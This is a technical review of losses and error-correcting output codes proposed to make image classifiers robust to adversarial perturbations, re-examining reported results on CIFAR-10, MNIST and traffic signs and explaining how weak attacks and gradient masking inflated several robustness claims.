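| Attack steps in training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 86.87% | 37.08% |
| 3 | Squared error | 87.31% | 40.46% |
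| 7 | Cross-entropy | 84.50% | 41.88% |
| 7 | Squared error | 84.52% | 44.76% |

Squared error raises robust accuracy by 3.4 points with three steps and 2.9 with seven, without lowering clean accuracy. Going from three steps to seven raises robust accuracy more, by 4.3 to 4.8 points, but lowers clean accuracy by over two points.

However, the squared-error networks trained on images from the angle attack, while the others trained on images from standard PGD, so some of the gain may come from the training attack rather than the loss. Hu and colleagues give no standard deviations for these four networks, which makes a gain of three points harder to judge. Losses that other researchers have designed specifically for adversarial training would be more appropriate baselines for squared error in this setting.

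### Guided complement entropy

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, proposed a loss that also controls how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Let rⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − p_y) be the share of wrong class j. Their loss is

GCE = p_y^α × [Σ_{j≠y} rⱼ log rⱼ] / log(K − 1)

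The sum is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal shares. The factor p_y^α gives equal shares more weight as the network becomes more confident in the true class. The robustness experiments use α = 1/3. (The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reverse the goal.) For the cat picture with logits (2, 1, 0), dog and ship have shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is −0.73. The loss approaches its minimum of −1 as cat's probability approaches 1 and the shares of dog and ship become equal.

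Chen and colleagues call this an "adversarial defense for free" because it needs no attacked images and does not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-56's clean error from 7.99% to 7.18%. The next table gives the same network's accuracy under attack. The first four attacks had a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack was targeted and had no fixed budget.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Guided complement entropy |
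|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| MIM, 40 steps | 0.0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 5.91% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Robust accuracy at this budget is at most 5.91%, because PGD fooled the network on all the other images. The true figure may be lower, because Chen and colleagues define the first four attacks with the training loss, guided complement entropy, which is a poor loss for an attacker to maximise. It reaches its maximum of 0 whenever a single wrong class has all the probability not assigned to the correct class. An attack that reaches (0.98, 0.02, 0) has maximised the loss, but the network still predicts cat.

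The results also suggest that the attacks missed some adversarial examples. Raising the CIFAR-10 budget from 0.12 to 0.2 lowers accuracy under MIM only from 13.1% to 12.7%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy is 38.78% under MIM but 2.22% under PGD. The MNIST network also keeps 25.6% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had no fixed budget and should have succeeded on every image.

Chen and colleagues report a further gain from combining their loss with adversarial training, but the gain was close to zero in that experiment, where both the training and test attacks used cross-entropy. Accuracy under PGD rose from 41.50% to 41.57% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.04, and from 83.67% to 83.85% on MNIST at 0.3.

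### Training at a high softmax temperature

A temperature τ can divide the logits before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ divides the scores here, whereas Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by τ, so their high temperatures correspond to low ones here. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then set τ back to 1 for testing and for the attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at τ = 100 had 95.05% accuracy on clean images and 94.29% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The same architecture trained at τ = 1 had 0% accuracy under that attack.

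Xuan and colleagues attribute the gain to more balanced learning. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the gradient for dog is 2.7 times the gradient for ship at τ = 1, but only 1.1 times at τ = 10. This balance may not last, because the network can restore the original ratio by making all its logits ten times larger.

Larger logits also explain the result under PGD. To give the true class a probability of 99% during training, its logit must exceed every other by at least 4.6τ, which is 46 at τ = 10 and 138 at τ = 30. When the attacker sets τ back to 1, the computed cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero for gaps above about 103. Accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% at τ = 10 to 91.09% at τ = 30. Attacking at τ = 1 therefore attenuates the gradients, although Xuan and colleagues write that it prevents this. Dividing the logits by the training temperature during the attack would avoid the problem.

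Yang's (2024) master's thesis from the same project, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*, includes the attacks needed to settle this question. All figures are for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The three L∞ attacks have a budget of 8/255. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy.

| Training temperature | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | Square Attack | Carlini–Wagner, L2 |
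|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 0% | 0.45% | 19.09% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 0.02% | 0.54% | 3.14% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 81.54% | 0.83% | 1.33% |
| 100 | 95.15% | 94.29% | 84.63% | 2.95% | 0.53% |
| 150 | 95.05% | 94.52% | 84.96% | 6.17% | 0.43% |

Square Attack uses no gradients, so zeros in the gradient cannot stop it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as a reason to trust AutoAttack results. At temperature τ = 100, Square Attack reduces accuracy from 95.15% to 2.95%. A vision transformer trained at the same temperature has 97.87% accuracy under PGD but only 3.08% under Square Attack. AutoAttack's first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, fails almost as badly as ordinary PGD, so running it alone would have missed this vulnerability.

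The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds more often on the ResNet-50 as the temperature rises. Yang kept the constant c at 0.01, and larger logits make the term c · f larger, so the attack puts more weight on fooling the network and less on keeping the change small. The last column is therefore not evidence that high temperatures make the network less robust.

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so networks that do not resist targeted attacks are not robust to untargeted ones either. Yang accepts that the networks do not resist targeted attacks, but still describes them as robust to untargeted ones. On this view, DLR and FAB do not count as untargeted because they select a wrong class to aim at.

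Yang also tried a high temperature in adversarial training, applying it only to the loss on clean images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 42.63% at τ = 1 to 49.16% at τ = 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. This gain should be checked with a targeted or gradient-free attack before anyone relies on it.

### Large-margin losses

A large-margin loss penalises a correct prediction that wins too narrowly. The simplest version is the cross-entropy with an offset m, which Brau and colleagues describe for networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant:

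loss = −log [exp(z_y − m) / (exp(z_y − m) + Σ_{i≠y} exp(zᵢ))]

With an offset of m = 3, the cat picture's logits of (2, 1, 0) give a loss of 2.41. If the network multiplies its logits by ten, the loss falls to 0.0009, although the decision boundary has not moved. A fixed Lipschitz constant prevents the network from lowering the loss this way, but an ordinary network can compensate for the offset by widening the gap between logits, without increasing the distance in pixels to the boundary.

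Elsayed and colleagues proposed a loss in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that estimates the distance in pixels. For a wrong class i, it has the form

loss = max(0, γ − (z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓzᵢ‖)

where γ is the distance the trainer wants. For an L∞ budget, the norm is the sum of the absolute values. Multiplying the logits by ten changes the numerator and denominator equally, so scaling no longer helps.

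The estimate is weak because it uses only the slope at the image itself. If the true class leads by 1 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated distance to the boundary is 10. But if the slope rises to 2 at a distance of 0.1, the boundary is only about 0.6 away. Training can lower this loss by flattening the network around each image, which also removes information that gradient attacks use. A fair test therefore has to include attacks that start further from the image or use no gradients.

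### Composite cross-entropy

Ding and Möller (2025), in *Effects of Composite Cross-Entropy Loss on Adversarial Robustness*, added a second cross-entropy term with a different target. In one version, the second target has a 1 for every class:

loss = w × (−log p_y) + (1/6) × Σᵢ (−log pᵢ)

They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise seven surgical tools in video frames, using w = 1 and w = 5/6. Divided by its total weight, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with softened labels. For w = 5/6, the target is 0.5 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the other six.

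Under PGD with a budget of 2, presumably on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the network trained with cross-entropy kept 2.57% accuracy. Networks trained with the composite loss at w = 5/6 kept 9.74% in one run and 31.09% in another. Ding and Möller's headline improvement of 31% comes from the second run. With w = 1, the two runs gave 17.73% and 20.03%. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 92.1% in all four runs. On an EfficientNet, the w = 5/6 loss raised accuracy under PGD only from 0% to 4.94%.

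A gain that is four times as large in one run as in another is hard to interpret. PGD may also be an unreliable test of this loss. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on single-step adversarial examples. Softening the labels alone raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%, which they attribute to gradient masking.

Ding and Möller also measured distances between the networks' logits. In the better w = 5/6 run, the average distance between classes was 0.66, compared with 11.84 for cross-entropy, but the spread within each class shrank almost as much, from 4.62 to 0.29. So most of the change is a reduction in scale, which does not by itself move the decision boundaries. Like Xuan and colleagues, Ding and Möller base their claims of robustness on PGD, although, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), AutoAttack had by then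 become the standard benchmark.

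## Do error-correcting codewords make a classifier harder to fool?

Error-correcting codewords add little robustness to a single network, but they seem to help when a separate network computes each bit. The best classifier of this kind kept 26.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, where ordinary networks keep almost none. This accuracy is less than half the 57% that first drew attention to the idea, and adversarial training of one large network does better.

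### Hadamard codewords, tanh and four networks

The figure of 57% comes from a 2019 paper by Verma and Swami, *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. They gave each class a row of a Hadamard matrix as its codeword, with 16, 32 or 64 entries of 1 or −1. The raw outputs z pass through tanh, and the probability of class k depends on how well the result matches that class's codeword cₖ:

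p(k) = max(tanh(z)·cₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(tanh(z)·cᵢ, 0)

The product tanh(z)·cₖ, which Verma and Swami call a correlation, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The max turns negative correlations into zero, since a probability cannot be negative. As before, the nearest codeword has the highest correlation.

Take eight-entry codewords for three classes:

- cat: (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)
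- dog: (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)
- ship: (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

Any two of these codewords differ in four positions, so the code can correct one wrong bit. Suppose every output for a cat picture has the right sign and a size of 0.9. The correlations are 7.2 for cat and 0 for dog and ship, which gives cat a probability of 1. If an attacker flips the second output from −0.9 to 0.9, the correlations become 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8. The probability of cat falls to 0.6, but the classifier still picks cat. Flipping the third output as well ties cat and dog at 3.6 each, and flipping the sixth too makes the classifier pick dog, by 5.4 to 1.8.

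Any two of the 16-entry Hadamard codewords differ in eight positions, and this minimum distance lets the code correct up to three wrong bits. Plotkin's bound implies that no 16-bit code for ten classes can have a larger minimum distance.

Verma and Swami also split the code among four networks that share no weights, so each network outputs four bits of a 16-bit code. They reasoned that the outputs of a single network tend to be wrong at the same time, which makes the code weaker than its minimum distance suggests.

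### The case for codewords

Verma and Swami first argue from the distance between target codes. One-hot targets differ in only two positions, so a large enough change to a single logit can cause an error. With a Hadamard code, an attacker has to change many outputs. If the outputs respond to the pixels about as strongly under both codes, moving them further takes a larger change to the image. Verma and Swami report observing similar responses on several datasets.

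That last observation is weak support because it concerns only the slope of z at each image. In a single network with a linear last layer, Hadamard targets are rotated one-hot targets, so in theory they should bring no gain unless it comes from tanh or the separate networks.

The second argument concerns confidence. Softmax gives two classes similar probabilities only when their logits are nearly equal, and it is highly confident in one class almost everywhere else. Suppose a two-class network outputs (6, −6), and an attacker raises the second logit to 10 without lowering the first. Softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.98. Verma and Swami's rule, used with one-hot targets and the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) in place of tanh, gives it 0.50. The attacker also has to lower the first logit to make this classifier confident in the second class.

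But both classifiers pick the wrong class in this example, so both predictions count as errors in robust accuracy. Large regions of low confidence are useful only if the system rejects low-confidence images or passes them to a person, and attackers cannot make the classifier confidently wrong.

### The reported gains

The table shows Verma and Swami's results on CIFAR-10. PGD had a budget of 0.031.

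| Network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax, one network | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 16-bit code, tanh, one network | 86.6% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| One-hot, logistic, several networks | 87.7% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| 16-bit code, tanh, four networks | 88.8% | 51.5% | 76.0% |
| 32-bit code, tanh, four networks | 89.1% | 57.4% | 78.0% |
| 64-bit code, tanh, four networks | 89.6% | 60.1% | 76.0% |
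| Adversarially trained, one-hot | 87.1% | 47.0% | 8.0% |

Neither the code nor the separate networks helped much alone against PGD, but together they raised accuracy by more than 40 points. The 16-bit ensemble also beat an adversarially trained network with about twenty times as many weights. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.3, the ensemble kept 92.9% accuracy, compared with 8.2% for the softmax network.

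The Carlini–Wagner results in the last column should have raised doubts. The attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it should eventually fool almost any network. It fooled the adversarially trained network on 92% of images but the coded ensembles on only about a quarter.

Verma and Swami concluded that their defense did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell quickly as the perturbation budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same curve that it did, because accuracy was still near 40% at a budget of 0.5.

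### Removing the logarithms

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. After computing the class probabilities, the program took their logarithm and fed the result into a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Logarithms are extremely steep near zero, and Verma and Swami's rule produces many zeros. In the decoding example, the unaltered cat picture gives dog and ship probabilities of exactly 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The max also makes the gradient zero whenever a class's correlation is negative, so the attack gets no information on how to raise that correlation.

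Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithm and the final squashing function from the model they attacked, and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss. These changes reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to under 20% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class and 100 steps per run, and counted an image as broken if any step of any run succeeded. Accuracy fell below 5%. Each of these additions usually lowers accuracy by only a few points, so the first repaired attack was evidently still failing on many images that could be broken.

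### Attacking the bits directly

In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) used targeted attacks instead. Their networks had one branch per bit, and all branches shared the first six layers. The code had 16 bits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 32 bits for 32 classes of German traffic signs.

They first adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack by replacing logits with correlations. It worked poorly on the longer code, and they suspected that correlations respond less to the pixels than the raw outputs do. They also noticed that an attack could change one output while hardly affecting the others. Their new attack uses this by minimising

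‖δ‖ − λ · min(minᵢ 2tᵢzᵢ(x + δ), m)

where tᵢ is bit i of the target class's codeword, zᵢ is the output before tanh, and λ balances the size of the change against its success. The inner minimum picks out the bit that is furthest from its target value, so the attack corrects the worst bit first and then moves on to the next. Once every bit has passed the margin m, only the size of the change matters.

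Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 test images per dataset with random target classes. The table shows success rates at the strongest settings. The last column gives the success rate of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on a one-hot network of the same basic design.

| Dataset | Bit attack, coded network | Adapted Carlini–Wagner, coded network | Carlini–Wagner, one-hot network |
|---|---|---|---|
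| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78.0% |

The attack had no fixed budget, so these rates cannot be converted into robust accuracy at 0.031, and the size of the changes is more informative. On CIFAR-10, the average successful change corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 3.1 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for the coded network and 2.6 for the one-hot network. The change needed to fool the coded network was thus about 20% larger, and it was about 40% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on traffic signs. The comparison is rough because each average covers only the successful attacks, but it suggests that the code makes the attack somewhat harder and does not come close to preventing it.

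Zhang and colleagues also tested the argument about confidence. With a margin of 0, adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 gave the target class an average probability of 0.546, which a system could treat as suspicious. Raising the margin to 5 increased the average to 0.993, above the 0.908 that unaltered images gave their true class. The attack still succeeded on 82.7% of images, down from 88.0%, though the changes to the images grew by about 40%. A confidence threshold therefore does not stop an attacker who knows about it. This matters for *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026), which uses Hadamard codes to detect attacked images.

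### Moving all the outputs at once

Zhang and colleagues' attack tries to make all 16 bits match the target codeword. This means changing all eight bits in which the target and true codewords differ, although changing five of those would put the output nearer to the target than to the true class. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, use a more efficient attack that requires only that the output match the target codeword better than any other.

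JMA treats the network as linear around the image, so that a change δ moves the outputs by Jδ, where J is the matrix of slopes of all outputs with respect to all pixels. Some movements of the outputs are cheap, because a small change to the image produces them, and others are expensive. The smallest change that moves the outputs by d has the squared size

dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

JMA finds the movement d that minimises this quantity among all those that make the classifier choose the target codeword. This is a standard problem with efficient solvers. Real networks are not linear, so the attack may have to take a small step in the resulting direction and repeat the calculation.

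Tondi and colleagues compared JMA with the bit attack on Hadamard-coded networks, using 200 images per dataset and random targets.

| Dataset | Bit attack: success | Average updates | Time per image | JMA: success | Average updates | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 1,347 | 2,173 s | 100% | 15 | 3 s |
| Traffic signs | 93% | 1,089 | 2,313 s | 98% | 29 | 9 s |
| MNIST | 73% | 1,921 | 2,755 s | 100% | 12 | 46 s |

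JMA also needed smaller changes on all three datasets. It succeeded on every MNIST image, which shows that many of the failures of Zhang and colleagues' attack on MNIST were due to the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the networks resisted their attack because robustness is easy to achieve on MNIST.

### Why independent bits helped less than hoped

Verma and Swami note that coding theory assumes random noise. An attacker, however, chooses the errors and can make more of them than the code corrects.

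The bits in these designs were also far from independent. Verma and Swami's 16-bit code corrects three wrong bits, but each of their four networks computes four, so fooling one network can produce more errors than the code can correct. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, all branches shared the same early features.

Even completely separate networks can make the same mistake if they learn the same task. In the eight-entry code above, the second bit separates cat from dog and ship, and the seventh bit does the same with the signs reversed. A change to a cat image that pushes one of these bits toward the wrong value will probably affect the other too. If both flip, all three classes tie with a correlation of 3.6, and the code's ability to correct one error doesn't help. Longer Hadamard codes can have the same flaw. In the standard construction, the first ten rows of the 32-entry matrix are the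 16-entry codewords written twice, so the extra bits add no new tasks unless the designer picks other rows.

True independence would also have a limited benefit. Suppose that flipping any one bit takes a change of L2 size a, and that the changes for different bits are at right angles to each other. Flipping five bits then takes a change of √5 × a, or about 2.2a, rather than 5a. Because each bit comes from an ordinary, undefended network, a is small, and so is 2.2a. In practice, as Zhang and colleagues observed, when the outputs are independent, an attacker can flip one bit without undoing the progress on another.

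### Making the binary tasks more diverse

Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, designed a code in which both the rows and the columns differ as much as possible. Each column is a binary task, and they measured how much information two tasks share about the classes, so a task and the same task with its labels swapped count as identical. Their CIFAR-10 classifier uses 30 bits. They also added a loss term that rewards uncertainty in each bit's output, which they describe as a form of label smoothing.

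Each bit has its own binary classifier, but the classifiers share the final layer and the first eight of the nine residual blocks in a ResNet-20. Song and colleagues found that removing this sharing lowered clean accuracy from 85.1% to 79.2% and accuracy under PGD from 71.6% to 51.1%. They attributed the drops to overfitting.

The 71.6% figure is for a budget of 0.04 and would be remarkable if correct. Song and colleagues knew of Tramèr and colleagues' criticism. They avoided the unstable logarithm and used the logit-difference loss, but they computed it from outputs that had already passed through tanh and did not target each wrong class in turn.

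Their comparison suggests that the attack was too weak. It left Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble with 63.1% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.04, although Verma and Swami's original PGD attack had reduced such an ensemble to 51.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues' attack suggests that the true accuracy is far lower.

The same doubt applies to Song and colleagues' results with adversarial training. Under PGD at 0.03, an adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 51.9% accuracy, their code without adversarial training had 59.6%, and the combination had 69.4%. The code's advantage over adversarial training needs a stronger test, because it was achieved without training on any attacked images.

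### A complete network for every bit

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, trained a separate small convolutional network for each bit, with no shared layers. They compared this design with ones where two or four bits shared most of their layers. The codes were random, with a required minimum distance between codewords and between tasks.

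Their attacks address most of the earlier objections. They ran PGD for 200 steps with both cross-entropy and the logit-difference loss, with and without tanh. In some versions, they counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier at any step. The table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy under any of their L∞ attacks at a budget of 0.031.

| Code length | Four bits share layers | Two bits share layers | No sharing |
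|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 bits | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

Sharing layers removes nearly all the robustness. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' result for Verma and Swami's ensemble, and it makes Song and colleagues' 71.6%, from classifiers that share almost everything, harder to believe. Separate networks are not sufficient, because an ordinary ensemble of 16 that all learned the ten-class task had almost no robust accuracy, so training on different binary tasks also appears to matter.

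Longer codes did not help the fully separate networks, although the 64-bit code can correct 15 wrong bits and the 16-bit code only three. Philippon and Gagné think this is because the tasks in their longer codes were less distinct. They also counted how many bits each attack flipped. When bits shared layers, the most common number equalled the code's minimum distance, as if the attack had moved the output all the way to another codeword. With separate networks, the counts varied more and were often only just large enough to change the class.

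The true robust accuracy of the best network is probably below 26.4%. Philippon and Gagné did not attack every wrong class separately, and they report neither repeated random starts nor an attack without gradients. In Tramèr and colleagues' evaluation, attacking each wrong class separately and repeating random starts lowered accuracy from under 20% to under 5%. Philippon and Gagné's result also depended on how they counted successes. The same cross-entropy attack left 41.1% accuracy when they counted only the final image and 26.4% when they counted a success at any step, so PGD often found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. However, accuracy fell to about zero for all their networks at a budget of 0.08, so there is no sign of the severe masking that affected the 2019 ensembles.

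### Codes with adversarial training

An attack on a whole 16-bit ensemble can succeed by flipping as few as four bits. Adversarial training on the resulting images then trains up to twelve of the networks on changes that were not aimed at them. Philippon and Gagné therefore attacked each binary network separately and trained it on its own adversarial examples.

| Adversarial examples for | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
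|---|---|---|---|
| each network separately | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| each network separately | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |
| the whole ensemble | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| the whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| the whole ensemble | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% |

Robust accuracy is again measured at a budget of 0.031, under a PGD attack that succeeds if the image at any step fools the classifier. Separate examples raised robust accuracy by seven to eight points. But Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one-hot network did better, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy at about the same budget. Their network was much larger than any of the 16 binary ones, so the comparison does not prove that the code is harmful. Philippon and Gagné did not adversarially train a one-hot network of their own design, so the code's contribution is unknown.

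### Learned codebooks and the choice of codeword for each class

To learn their codewords, Chou and Chen first train a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar outputs, while penalizing output bits that behave alike. They then use each class's average output as its codeword and train further to push the codewords apart. In one variant, they then fix the codewords and train a new network from scratch to output them.

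This variant had the best accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, at 14.51%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. On traffic signs it reached 12.96% under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 57.85%, versus 92% for the ordinary network. The other two variants did worse under PGD on traffic signs than a baseline with the same kind of pretraining but no codewords.

Chou and Chen tested only against FGSM and PGD, did not state the budget, and did not adapt the attacks to the code. Their tests therefore address none of the objections to the 2019 results, and the figures they report are low even under these tests.

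With a fixed set of codewords, the designer still has to decide which class gets which one. In *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023) tested all 3.6 million assignments of several codes to the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using linear classifiers and unaltered images. With one 8-bit code, accuracy on MNIST ranged from about 77% to 88.5% depending on the assignment alone.

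The best assignments gave similar codewords to similar classes. If cat and dog share most of their bits, few of the binary classifiers have to separate them, so the classifiers' tasks are easier. On CIFAR-10, such assignments averaged about 32.5%, while those that gave similar codewords to dissimilar classes averaged about 25.5%.

Researchers working on robustness have usually given similar classes, such as cat and dog, very different codewords, so that an attacker has to flip more bits to confuse them. Evron and colleagues suggest that this may trade clean accuracy for robustness, while giving similar classes similar codewords may do the opposite. They ran no attacks, and they call for experiments that isolate the effect. The assignment of codewords to classes matters less for Hadamard codes, because every pair of codewords is equally far apart, and accuracy varied little between assignments.

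### Secret codewords

Saito and Roy's secret key and the multi-way encoding of Kim and colleagues are best understood as defences against transfer attacks only.

An attacker who has the weights can get a good estimate of secret codewords by averaging the network's outputs over a few labelled images of each class. An older attack called LOTS does not need the codewords. It changes an image until the network's outputs resemble the average outputs for images of the target class. Tondi and colleagues ran it on their Hadamard-coded CIFAR-10 network, using averages over 50 images, and it reached the target class every time.

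## Does pulling each class towards a fixed centre help?

Fixed centres alone do not make a classifier robust. The best-known method of this kind is the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. Their CIFAR-10 network kept about a quarter of its accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, but Tramèr and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to less than 0.5% by targeting each wrong centre in turn. An adversarially trained MMC network reached 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but no one has shown that the centres contributed to this.

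### How the MMC loss works

Each class has a centre, which is a fixed point in the space of the network's features. The features are the numbers that an ordinary classifier would pass to its last layer. Training pulls the features z of an image towards the centre μ_y of its class:

MMC loss = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

The classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. The centres are thus codewords, trained with squared error and without tanh.

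Pang and colleagues compute the centres before training. All have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. For cats, dogs and ships, the centres could be:

- cat: (10, 0)
- dog: (−5, 8.66)
- ship: (−5, −8.66)

If a cat picture has features (6, 2), their squared distance is 20 from the cat centre, 165 from the dog centre and 235 from the ship centre. The classifier picks cat, and the loss is 10.

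The fixed centres in the MMC loss form a simplex, so the loss is equivalent to one-hot squared error if the features come from a linear layer. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' networks trained with squared error to zero at a perturbation size of 8/255.

### The argument from density

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more training images than learning an ordinary one. New images are expensive, so Pang and colleagues tried to pack the features of existing images more densely, hoping to give each image enough close neighbours for robust learning.

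They define density as the number of training features in a thin shell between two nearby values of the loss, divided by the volume of the shell. Under the MMC loss, all features with loss C lie on a sphere around the centre, and the sphere shrinks as C falls. This gives

density ∝ N_y · p_y(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

where N_y is the number of training images in the class, p_y(C) describes how common the loss value C is among them, and d is the number of features. (The exponent should be (d−2)/2, because the thickness of the shell also depends on C, but this hardly matters when d is large.)

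Softmax cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it can keep falling as the features move outwards. In the version that Pang and colleagues analyse, the density can approach zero as the loss approaches zero. Images in the same shell must also share a true class and a runner-up class, so on CIFAR-10 each group averages 500 images, compared with 5,000 for MMC.

However, the theorem doesn't cover ordinary cross-entropy, because it requires the two classes to have different spreads and ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to equal spreads. For that case, Pang and colleagues conclude only that the loss has no explicit control over density. Density also depends on the scale of the features, so halving every feature and every centre multiplies it by 2^d without changing any decisions.

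### Do dense features protect an image?

A small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. In the earlier bound, (D/2 − r)/L, packing the features tightly reduces only r, their distance from the right centre. Ten centres of length 10 are 14.9 apart, so even a network that puts every image's features exactly on the right centre has a guaranteed radius of 7.45/L, which is 0.07 if the Lipschitz constant L is 100.

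Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the link between density and robustness in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 with ordinary cross-entropy for 400 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. By then, the features of each class were tightly clustered around their mean compared with the distance between classes, and the class means formed a simplex, a pattern known as neural collapse. Cross-entropy therefore eventually produces much the same arrangement of training-image features that the MMC loss imposes.

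This arrangement withstood random noise but not attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD fooled the networks on all the training images, and targeted attacks always produced the chosen class. The attacks moved features close in direction to the mean of a wrong class, rather than into the empty space between clusters.

Dense clustering is not necessary for robustness either. Adversarial training also produced neural collapse, with clean and attacked images clustering around the same simplex. But TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version, produced robust networks in which the collapse was about ten times weaker by Su and colleagues' measures.

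Features of new images are much more scattered. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports an average angle of 66.8° between an image's features and the vector for its own class, and 90.0° between its features and the vectors for other classes. With a distance-based classifier, the angles were 74.3° and 101.3°. The paper argues that lower sensitivity to changes in the features improves robustness but can make classes harder to tell apart.

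### The original results

Pang and colleagues compared the MMC loss with several alternatives on a ResNet-32. The centre loss learns its centres during training and must be combined with cross-entropy, or all features and centres shrink to zero. The Gaussian mixture loss learns a centre and a spread for each class. The Max-Mahalanobis classifier uses the same fixed centres as MMC, but applies softmax cross-entropy to the distances. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255.

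| Training loss | Clean | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps | Targeted, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | ≤ 1% |
| Centre loss | 92.8% | 4.4% | 4.3% | ≤ 1% |
| Gaussian mixture | 92.5% | 19.8% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| Max-Mahalanobis classifier | 92.4% | 16.5% | 9.7% | ≤ 1% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% | 26.6% |

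Pang and colleagues took the result for random centres as evidence that density helps even without ideal spacing, and that ideal spacing helps further. Their other results cast doubt on both conclusions. At a budget of 16/255, the MMC network had 17.5% accuracy under untargeted PGD but 13.4% under targeted PGD, so the untargeted attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The same happened on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where accuracy was 21.9% under the untargeted attack and 15.1% under the targeted one.

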